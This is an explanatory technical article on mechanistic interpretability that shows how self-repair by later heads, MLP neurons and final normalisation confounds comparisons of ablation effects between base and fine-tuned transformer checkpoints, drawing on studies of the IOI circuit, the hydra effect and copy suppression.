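# Self-repair as a confound when ablation effects are compared before and after fine-tuning

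## What it means to ablate the same component in two checkpoints

Ablation is a way to find out what the parts of a neural network do. A researcher runs a trained model on some input, overwrites the output of one part during the run, and measures how much the model's answer changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), most studies in the field use ablation to judge how much a part matters for a task, measured as the gap in performance between the full model and the model with that part ablated.

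Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset, such as instructions, arithmetic problems or examples of a single task. It normally changes the weights but not the architecture, so every component of the base model has a counterpart in the same position in the fine-tuned one. Researchers can therefore ablate the same component in both checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) and compare the damage to the output. Self-repair, also called compensation, complicates this comparison. Later parts of a network often make up for some of what an ablation removes, so the damage to the output can understate what the component contributed.

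### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

Ablation studies mostly rely on the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

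Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones (its attention pattern), takes a weighted mix of the stream's contents at those positions, and adds a transformed version to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can remove one head without changing the others in that layer. The other kind of layer, the MLP, consists of neurons and processes each position separately. A head, an MLP layer and a single neuron all count as components. A circuit is the set of components, with the connections between them, that carries out a given behaviour.

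Two steps lead from the final stream to the logits. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*:

logits = (z / σ(z)) · G · W_U

Here z is the final residual stream, σ(z) is the root mean square of its entries, G holds a learned gain for each dimension, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one column per token. Dividing by σ is the final normalisation. (GPT-2, the usual example in this literature, uses a similar normalisation that also subtracts the mean of the entries.) If σ is fixed, the formula is linear and each logit is a sum with one term per component. But σ depends on the whole stream, so removing one component changes σ and rescales the terms of all the others.

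### Three kinds of ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt.

Definitions of the last term vary slightly. Li and Janson draw the other prompt at random from the same task, whereas *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) pairs each prompt with a counterfactual version of itself. The prompts used to compute a mean also need to be chosen carefully, because the average preserves whatever they all have in common.

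### The indirect object task

Much of what researchers know about self-repair comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this task. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names and measured the logit margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts the margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A margin of 3.56 on a single prompt means that "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

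The circuit they found has 26 heads. In outline it finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice, and copies the one that is left. Nine of the heads serve to detect and locate the repeated name. The other seventeen fall into four groups, labelled by layer and head number:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name-movers' attention away from the repeated name (S, for subject) |
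| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the correct name and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little in the intact model; help to carry the answer once the name-movers are gone |

It is not obvious why a model would contain heads that push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name-movers keep the model from putting too much probability on one answer, which would limit the loss when that answer is wrong.

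The backups are a looser group than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues found them by ablating all three name-movers together and looking for heads that now affected the margin directly. They kept the heads that belonged to no other group and passed a 2% threshold, which they called arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name-movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mostly to the repeated name. "Backup" therefore describes how a head responded to one ablation in one checkpoint, and the list may not hold after fine-tuning.

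### Direct, indirect and total effect

An ablated head can alter the margin by two routes. Its own term drops out of the sum that makes up the logits, and the later components that read its output compute something different. McGrath and colleagues took over the standard vocabulary of causal inference to separate these routes. Their definitions amount to four runs of the model on the same prompt:

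1. Run the model untouched, and record the margin and the output of every component.
2. Ablate the head and let everything after it recompute. The change in the margin is the total effect.
3. Ablate the head again, but hold all other components at the outputs recorded in the first run. The change in the margin is the direct effect.
4. Give the head its normal output back, and set the other components to the outputs they had in the second run. The change in the margin is the indirect effect.

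An ordinary ablation experiment consists of the first two runs, so it measures the total effect. The direct effect can be calculated without a separate run because the logits are linear once σ is fixed. To find the head's term in the margin, one applies the gains to the head's output, divides by the σ of the intact run, and multiplies by the difference between the unembedding columns of the two names. This is called direct logit attribution. With zero ablation, the direct effect is exactly the negative of that term. With resample ablation, it is the term for the replacement output minus the term for the original, which is nearly the same if the replacement favours neither name.

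With σ fixed, the direct and indirect effects also sum exactly to the total effect, because outputs add in the residual stream. In any real ablation σ can change, and its change adds a third term to the sum.

A head's position in the circuit determines whether its direct or indirect effect dominates. Name-movers are at the end of the circuit and affect the margin directly. S-inhibition heads affect it mainly by changing where the name-movers attend. The heads that detect the repeated name do so at an earlier token position. A component can affect the next-token logits directly only from the final position, so these heads affect the margin only indirectly.

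### Self-repair as a difference between two effects

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Both changes are the ablated model's value minus the intact model's. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct token. A resample ablation brings that close to zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If nothing later in the model responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, meaning that later components and the final normalisation restored 0.3 of the 0.5 that the ablation removed. The repair fraction ρ is therefore 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The same definition applies to the IOI margin, because a margin is the difference between two logits.

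This quantity is the net of everything the head's own term doesn't explain, so 0.3 could mean that one backup added 0.3, or that several components added 0.5 while others subtracted 0.2. It can also be negative. If the logit in the example had fallen by 0.7, the formula would give −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call that case downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the head and nothing is repaired.

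Breakage is normal for some heads. For example, ablating an S-inhibition head lowers the margin, although the head itself writes little towards either name. The formula then gives a large negative number, but only because the name-movers depend on their input. Self-repair as defined here, and therefore ρ, is informative only for components that act on the output directly. Rushing and Nanda list this restriction to direct effects as a strong limitation of their work. Even for name-movers, ρ needs careful interpretation, because a direct effect near zero in the denominator gives extreme values.

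### The comparison at issue

To find out what fine-tuning did to head h, a researcher ablates it in the base model, records the average drop in the margin, and then does the same in the fine-tuned model. If the drop is larger in the fine-tuned model, the researcher would naturally infer that fine-tuning strengthened h. If the drop is negligible in the base model but substantial in the fine-tuned model, they would infer that fine-tuning built a new circuit that includes h.

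Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) take the first reading in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, which raised its average margin from about 3.5 to 11.56 in three epochs (passes through the training data). Then they ablated the same groups of heads, taken from the original circuit, in both models. The margin changed much more in the fine-tuned model, and they concluded that the groups had "surged in their capability" to do their jobs. They also supported this claim with evidence other than ablation. The direct logit attribution of individual heads had grown, and patching attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original raised the original's margin. But fine-tuning had also changed the components that respond to an ablation, which bears on what the ablation result can mean. Head 10.10, a backup in the base model, had become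 a name-mover, and its contribution to the intact model had risen from 0.4 to 1.8.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) take the second reading in *Thinking Sparks!*. They mapped circuits for mathematical reasoning in base models and in further-trained versions, and called a head emergent if it appeared only in the later circuit. To confirm that such heads mattered, they zero-ablated about five to ten of them in the trained model and took the loss of performance as strong causal evidence for newly acquired reasoning circuits. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with thirty problems, fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. On the 2025 contest, the difference was three problems. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the same kind of ablation raised the 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. These results are weak evidence for new circuits, even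 before accounting for self-repair.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked whether models fine-tuned from Llama-7B still use the base model's circuit to track which object is in which box. They ablated every head outside the base model's 72-head circuit. In the base model, the circuit alone matched the full model's accuracy of 0.66. In a version fine-tuned on arithmetic, the same 72 heads reached 0.73, against 0.82 for the full model, and a new search found a 175-head circuit that roughly contained the old one. They concluded from these ablations that fine-tuning had enhanced an existing mechanism and added components to it, rather than creating a new one.

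Within a single model, self-repair does limited harm to circuit discovery, which, as Rushing and Nanda point out, only has to sort components into important and unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, so a component is usually classified correctly even when ablation heavily understates its effect. A comparison between checkpoints lacks this tolerance for error because its conclusion depends on the size of the effect.

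Ablating a head causes a drop that depends on both what the head contributes and how later components and the final normalisation respond to its removal. Fine-tuning may have changed both. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that the response differs between some base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model.

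## How later heads and MLPs make up for an ablated component

Researchers first saw self-repair while checking whether their account of a circuit was complete. Wang and colleagues had noticed that most types of head in the IOI circuit came in several copies, so they ablated all three known name-movers at once to find out whether they had overlooked any. The model's margin for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, even though these heads had raised it more than any others and the model should have had little basis for preferring "Mary" without them.

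### Backup name-movers in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation in this experiment. They computed each average over a second set of prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. A name-mover's average output over these prompts still indicates that a name should come next, but it no longer favours a particular one.

To find the heads that had taken over, they used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the margin. They ran the model on an IOI prompt and replaced one head's output with its output on the matching three-name prompt, while holding every other head at its original output. The resulting change in the margin is close to the head's direct effect, but it also includes any response from later MLPs. In the intact model, the three name-movers and the two negative name-movers have the largest effects.

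With the name-movers ablated, the same test gave a different ranking. Heads that had contributed only slightly to the margin, including some S-inhibition heads and the eight backup name-movers, now contributed the most. The two negative name-movers' effects on the margin also became less negative, and head 10.7's became positive.

The margin therefore persisted because the backup heads added to it and the negative name-movers subtracted less from it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) compared the direct contribution of every later head before and after the ablation, and attributed 39% of the total change to the two negative heads, which lower the logit of a name the model is already predicting.

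Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured how much the backup heads contributed. When they ablated the name-movers, the margin fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups' contribution grew step by step as more name-movers were ablated, while that of randomly chosen heads stayed flat.

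A rise in the backups' direct contribution does not prove that they kept the margin up, since other changes might have cancelled it. Gong and colleagues therefore ablated the name-movers again, this time freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms the backups' role. The drop was only about half of the 1.11 by which their contribution had grown, probably because components outside the frozen set, such as the negative name-movers, could still respond to the missing signal.

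### The hydra effect in whole layers

Wang and colleagues studied only one model, GPT-2 small, on one artificial task, IOI. They also suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network so that it learns to do without them. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a larger model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter language model with 32 layers from DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

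They tested it on factual recall, using 1,209 prompts from the Counterfact dataset. Each prompt names a subject and a relation, and the model must supply the object. For example, one prompt asks for the sport that Honus Wagner plays professionally, which is baseball. They measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest, minus the average logit over all tokens.

McGrath and colleagues ablated either all the attention heads in a layer or its MLP, at the final token position. They used resample ablation and repeated it with outputs from 15 other prompts, because single replacements gave widely varying results. Averaged over the replacements, the ablated component's direct effect was close to zero, as intended.

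For most prompts and layers, the direct effect of such an ablation was larger than the total effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because it also includes any disruption of later layers. Outside the last layers, the two effects were also poorly correlated, so a layer's direct effect did not reliably predict how much damage its ablation would do.

To find out where the difference came from, they measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed far more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that regrew its lost heads. In the intact model, many late MLPs lowered the logit of the top token, which the paper calls erasure. After the ablation, they lowered it less.

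For a quantitative result they added up all of these changes. If m is the ablated attention layer and L the last layer, the compensatory effect is:

CE = Σ ΔDE(attention layer l), for l from m + 1 to L
  + Σ ΔDE(MLP layer l), for l from m to L

ΔDE is a layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect in the intact model. The MLP sum starts one layer earlier because each layer's MLP in this model comes after the attention heads, so ablating a head can change the output of the MLP in the same layer. The formula has no separate term for the final normalisation.

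McGrath and colleagues then fitted a line for each attention layer, relating the direct effect removed on each prompt to the compensatory effect that followed. There was no clear relation for early layers, which have almost no direct effect for later layers to restore, or for the very last layers, which have few layers after them. The relation was strong in between and peaked at layer 23, where compensation accounted for 92% of the variance. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so later layers restored only part of the loss. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, they restored about 70%, a repair fraction ρ of about 0.7.

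The source of the compensation changed with depth. After ablations of earlier layers, most of it came from later attention layers. By layer 22, the MLPs' response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost the entire response came from MLPs erasing less. The relation is therefore tightest at a depth where the compensation comes mostly from reduced MLP erasure rather than from other heads taking over.

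### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole attention layer removes dozens of heads at once, and Counterfact prompts are all of one type. Rushing and Nanda suspected that such drastic ablations might explain why direct and total effects were so poorly correlated, and that smaller ablations would give cleaner results. They therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text.

Their main experiment used the open model Pythia-1B and one million tokens from the Pile, its training dataset. For every head, they measured the average direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. Then they resample-ablated the head, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, and measured the average change in that logit. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. This was true even of heads in the last layer, which have no attention heads or MLPs after them.

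Most heads have a noticeable direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so an average over all text mostly reflects tokens where the head has little effect. To compare models, Rushing and Nanda therefore used only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect. They found self-repair of many later heads in every model they tested, including several sizes of Pythia, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B. The repair was generally incomplete, and ablation still caused a small but measurable loss.

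The averages hide a great deal of variation. Rushing and Nanda plotted results on 5,000 individual tokens for four heads in Pythia-410M, chosen by hand as illustrations. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the ablation had removed, leaving the correct token with a higher logit than in the intact model. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the direct effect. This is more surprising for head 20.14 because its direct effect was often large. Rushing and Nanda took this as a hint that later components may restore the direct effect of some heads almost completely.

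Smaller ablations thus did not produce cleaner results. Rushing and Nanda rejected rules such as "late heads are repaired by 70%". The 70% figure for Chinchilla is consistent with this because it is an average for whole layers on one type of prompt, but it cannot be applied to single heads or other text. In a comparison of two checkpoints, an average repair fraction from a few dozen prompts may also be far from the true one.

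Ablating some heads may trigger no self-repair. Rushing and Nanda informally report seeing none for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, or for induction heads, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that it will follow again.

### Dividing the repair among heads, MLPs and normalisation

The self-repair of a head's direct effect can come from later heads, from later MLPs or from the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda separated the three with this equation:

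self-repair = Σ ΔDE(later heads) + Σ ΔDE(later MLPs) + normalisation term

The calculation takes five steps:

1. Run the intact model. Record the logit of the correct token and the direct effect of every component from the ablated head onwards.
2. Ablate the head and record the same quantities again. To compute the direct effects, keep dividing by the σ of the intact run.
3. Calculate self-repair as Δlogit − ΔDE.
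4. Add up the changes in direct effect over all later heads, and do the same for all later MLPs.
5. Subtract both sums from the self-repair. What remains is the normalisation term.

In the earlier example, the head has a self-repair of 0.3. If the direct effects of later heads rise by 0.10 in total and those of later MLPs by 0.08, the normalisation term is the remaining 0.12.

The normalisation term is a remainder, so it includes every effect of the change in σ. The new σ rescales both what the intact model was already writing towards the token and the changes that later heads and MLPs have made. The sums for heads and MLPs are net figures, as is self-repair itself.

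### Why a smaller residual stream raises the surviving logits

Normalisation can contribute to self-repair even though it holds no information about the task. Rushing and Nanda explained this effect using the simplest case, a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. In these models, the heads and MLP of a layer work in parallel on the same input, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head.

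Let z and σ again be the final residual stream and its divisor, and let w be the unembedding column of the correct token, with the learned gains included. In the intact model:

logit = (z · w) / σ

The ablation changes the head's output by Δh. The stream becomes z + Δh, and σ takes a new value σ′. The new logit is:

logit′ = (z · w) / σ′ + (Δh · w) / σ′

The change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original σ, is ΔDE = (Δh · w) / σ. Substituting this and the first equation gives:

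logit′ = (σ/σ′) · logit + (σ/σ′) · ΔDE

Subtracting the original logit gives the equation in the paper:

Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, so one more subtraction yields a compact form:

self-repair = (σ/σ′ − 1) · (logit + ΔDE)

The second bracket is the logit that would survive the ablation if σ stayed the same. When the ablation makes the residual stream smaller, σ′ is below σ, so the first bracket is positive and the surviving logit grows. Even a slight change in σ matters because it rescales the whole surviving logit. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. Normalisation then restores 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, which is 38% of what the ablation removed.

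Whether the stream does become smaller depends on its direction relative to the head's output. If h is that output and the ablation replaces it with zeros, the squared length of the new stream is:

|z − h|² = |z|² − 2(z · h) + |h|²

Removing a head's output h from the residual stream z shrinks the stream if z · h is greater than half of |h|², that is, if the output points sufficiently in the same direction as the stream. Rushing and Nanda argue that this is common when a head has a high direct effect, because other components are then usually promoting the same token. An output from unrelated text rarely points in the stream's direction, so substituting it for the original does not restore the lost length.

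Their measurements agree with this. They resample-ablated head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it showed the effect well, and looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest. The ratio σ/σ′ was above one for about 91% of these tokens. Other types of ablation change the length of the stream by different amounts. When they zero-ablated another last-layer head, the correct token's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been contributing to it, and only the normalisation can have caused that rise.

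Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models and layers, normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They describe this as an indication that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. The estimate covers only the 2% of tokens with the highest direct effects, where the argument above predicts an unusually strong effect. They also capped each token's value between 0 and 100%, because a few extreme ratios otherwise dominated the average. They note that the capped average of 30% could partly reflect normalisation restoring more than the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and little on the rest. Elsewhere, they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

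Their estimate also concerns the logit of a single token, but the same equation holds for a logit margin, which is often much smaller. On an IOI prompt with a margin of 3.56, a ratio of 1.02 would restore at most about 0.07. Normalisation should therefore matter less in studies that use margins, and the available results point that way. When Gong and colleagues kept normalisation at its values from the intact model, the backup name-movers still showed about 80% of the growth in importance that followed the loss of the name-movers. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the signal of key neurons with its value on an opposite prompt, and calculated that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the later responses they examined. But such a replacement need not reduce the norm of the residual stream, and they advise controlling for normalisation whenever an ablation deletes a component's output.

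### Neurons that stop erasing

McGrath and colleagues found erasure in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons and used a small example to explain how it produces self-repair. In their example, an early component P adds x to a logit. A later component N reads P's output and adds −0.7x to the same logit, for a total of 0.3x. Zero-ablating P removes x, but it also removes N's −0.7x, which depended on P's output. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3x. Since P's direct effect is x, self-repair has made up for 0.7x, and ρ is 0.7.

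Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. The repair fraction is the share of P's contribution that N was cancelling before the ablation, and no other component has taken over P's function. If N cancelled P completely, ablating P would leave the logit unchanged, however large P's contribution was. The mechanism requires N to depend on P. If a third component drove both of them, N would go on subtracting after P was ablated, and there would be no repair. Ahmad and colleagues call a component that behaves like N a counterweight, and the negative name-movers in the IOI circuit belong in the same category.

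Rushing and Nanda looked for such neurons by ablating head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which sits just before the final MLP layer. They selected the tokens on which that MLP layer restored the most, and for each token they picked the neuron that restored the most. In many cases this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer's total effect was usually to raise the logit, so measuring only that total would miss the neurons that erase.

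A few neurons can account for a large part of the repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 and looked at the tokens on which it had the highest direct effect. In over 40% of these cases, the most active repairing neuron of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They found similar concentration in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models.

The neurons that repair an ablated head seem to vary with the text. For head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that restored the most on each token, and no neuron appeared on the list for more than 16% of tokens. Some of the strongest repairing neurons are not erasing neurons. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked one typically had a negative effect in the intact model.

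By one estimate, about 60% of the neurons in the final layer hardly change after an ablation, while the other 40% change slightly and largely cancel one another out. The strongest repairing neurons can together contribute more repair than the layer as a whole, because many others act in the opposite direction.

### How the balance differs between models

Backups, counterweights and normalisation can all contribute to the repair after a single ablation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured all three together on the IOI task in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They zero-ablated retrieval heads, which attend to the correct name and raise its logit, much as the name-movers do in GPT-2 small. They divided the repair of the margin into three parts, due to the heads that suppress the predicted name, all other heads and MLPs, and the final normalisation.

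In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of this, weaker suppression 0.32, and normalisation 0.14. Weaker suppression can restore at most 0.41 logits, because that is how much the suppressing heads took off the margin in the intact model. So when Gupta and colleagues ablated twenty or more heads, the other heads and MLPs supplied at least twice as much repair as the suppressing heads. With more than about 140 heads ablated, the normalisation term turned slightly negative, adding to the damage.

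They then compared six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they chose an ablation to remove a direct effect of roughly 0.8 logits and measured the results on 2,000 new prompts. The table gives the averages in logits. Its last column is the total repair divided by the removed direct effect.

| Model | Direct effect removed | Repair by weaker suppression | Repair by other heads | Repair by MLPs | Repair by normalisation | Drop in margin | ρ |
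|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 1.08 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 1.28 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 1.04 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

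The three smallest models overcorrected on average. Their margins were slightly higher without the retrieval heads than with them, so the drop is negative. The three largest models restored less than half of what they had lost. Normalisation supplied between 1% and 15% of the removed direct effect, well below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda estimated for single logits.

Even models with similar totals reached them in different ways. Pythia-410M relied mainly on weaker suppression, whereas Pythia-1B relied almost entirely on other heads. The boundary between these categories is somewhat uncertain, because Gupta and colleagues classed two heads per model as suppressors from their weights, and any suppressor they missed would count among the other heads.

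One source of repair can also replace another. In Pythia-1B, a single backup head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response among the other heads. When Gupta and colleagues froze it at its intact output, the margin fell by only a further 0.10 and was still above its intact value. When they also froze the two suppressing heads, the margin was 0.82 below its intact value, about the same as the direct effect they had removed. This is probably because the suppressing heads respond to the strength of the name's signal where they read it. They would then keep suppressing the name while the backup head restores that signal, but suppress it less when the backup head is frozen, which supplies the repair instead.

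The study tested one trained model of each size on one task, so it cannot establish that size itself causes the decline in repair. It does show that repair can vary widely between models that perform the task similarly well. All six models preferred the correct name on at least 99% of prompts, with margins between 3.95 and 5.05 before ablation. Yet removing a direct effect of about 0.8 logits raised the margin by 0.23 in Pythia-1B and lowered it by 0.58 in Pythia-12B.

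## Whether compensation is triggered by the ablation or already present

Compensation becomes visible only when a researcher ablates something, but the ablation does not necessarily trigger it. The later component may be a dormant backup, which contributes nothing until the primary component fails and then replaces its contribution. Or it may already have been opposing the primary component's signal, and contributes more after the ablation because it has less to oppose. The difference matters when comparing checkpoints, because only the opposing component is already active in the intact model.

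### Erasure and self-repair as toy functions

McGrath and colleagues captured the difference in a simple equation. An early component passes on its input u, so its output x equals u in the intact model. A later component adds f, which gives the final output:

y = x + f

Ablating the early component sets x to 0. McGrath and colleagues asked which functions f would leave y unchanged by this, and gave two:

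- Erasure: f = −x
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

The ablation has zero total effect in both cases, because y stays at 0 with erasure and at u with self-repair. The later component's contribution also rises by u in both. Both functions count as self-repair under Rushing and Nanda's definition, so "switch" is a clearer name for the function that turns on.

An experiment that records only the change in f after a full ablation cannot distinguish erasure from a switch. Measuring f in the intact model distinguishes them, as does weakening x instead of removing it. The table gives f in each case and includes a third possibility, a gradual backup with f = u − x.

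| Value of x | Erasure | Switch | Gradual backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (intact) | −u | 0 | 0 |
| u/2 (half strength) | −u/2 | u | u/2 |
| 0 (ablated) | 0 | u | u |

A gradual backup and a switch look identical in the intact model and after a full ablation, and only the half-strength test distinguishes them. A gradual backup also resembles erasure in that each unit of lost signal adds one unit to f.

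### Copy suppression

The first component for which researchers worked out erasure in detail was head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name-movers in the IOI circuit. McDougall and colleagues studied it on ordinary text and found that its main job is copy suppression, which has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
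2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights support this account. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that the head lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also removed everything from the head except copy suppression, keeping only its attention to the tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly and the part of its output that lowers those tokens' logits. This reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's predictions.

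In the IOI task, the name-movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses it. When a researcher ablates the name-movers, the head has little left to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads, and almost all of that share therefore comes from these heads suppressing "Mary" less.

The backup name-movers work differently. McDougall and colleagues calculated from the weights how a name-mover's output changes where later heads attend. When a name-mover copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backups attend to it less. So the name-movers suppress the backups in the intact model, and ablating the name-movers removes that suppression. This fits either a switch or a gradual backup.

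It is not clear what the restraining signal is, but for most backups it must be something in the name-movers' output other than the part that raises the name's logit. Those backups responded to the ablation in much the same way when McDougall and colleagues left that part out.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the primary component's signal to distinguish a switch from a gradual response. They used pairs of prompts that ask whether a statement is true or false. The statements in each pair differ in the wording of only one attribute, which makes one true and the other false. The margin is the average logit of the correct answer's variants (such as "True" and "true") minus that of the wrong answer's variants.

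Suppose the primary component has activation a on one prompt and a′ on its partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with any value v then corresponds to a dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 is the component's normal value, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the partner's value. At 0 the component favours neither answer, and at −1 it favours the wrong answer as strongly as it normally favours the right one.

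Standard ablations can give doses far from 0. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, m is 2. On the true statement Δ is −2, and zero ablation gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which pushes the signal well past its value for a false statement. On the false statement Δ is +2 and the dose is +2, so zero ablation strengthens the signal instead of removing it.

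Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference prompts are balanced, but not for every pair. When a pair's two activations are close together, Δ is small, and a slight mismatch between the mean and the midpoint produces a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues recorded doses with magnitudes up to 5.1. Resample ablation with prompts from the same task usually gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the other prompt has the same answer. The same procedure can therefore give different doses for different prompts and checkpoints.

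### The nested intervention

Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, the primary component was one or two MLP neurons. Setting these neurons to their values on the partner prompt removed 53–57% of the margin, summed over the two prompts.

They then searched the weights for units that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "false" and "wrong". Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were single directions in the output of a head or an MLP. To find how much one of these units contributes at a given dose, they did the following:

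1. Run the prompt with the primary component at dose λ, and record the margin.
2. Run the partner prompt with its primary component at the same dose, and record the unit's activation.
3. Run the original prompt at dose λ again, but give the unit its activation from the partner prompt. Record the margin.
4. Subtract this margin from the one in the first run. The difference is the unit's contribution, E.

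E is positive when the unit supports the correct answer at that dose and negative when it opposes it. E includes the unit's effects through later components, unlike the direct effects used in most studies of self-repair. The intervention is nested because it measures one component in a model where another is already at an altered dose.

### A straight-line law

For most units, the contribution changed steadily with the dose, and Ahmad and colleagues described it with a straight line:

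E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is what the unit contributes when the primary component is neutral. They fitted it separately for true and false statements. The slope, γ, measures how strongly the unit responds to the primary component's signal. They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the signal on.

Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral is a clear counterweight, with an average intercept of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. On the fitted line, it lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 at the neutral dose, and by almost nothing at −1. At the neutral dose, then, the neuron still opposes the correct answer, but less strongly than in the intact model. A researcher who used that dose for ablation would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and might mistake this for self-repair.

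The toy functions fit the same scheme if removing the signal corresponds to a dose of 0. Erasure has an intercept of 0 and a slope of −u. A gradual backup has the same slope but an intercept of u, so its contribution in the intact model is u − u = 0. So a counterweight in this sense need not lower the margin in the intact model, as long as it opposes changes in the primary signal. Of the three functions, only the switch does not follow the law.

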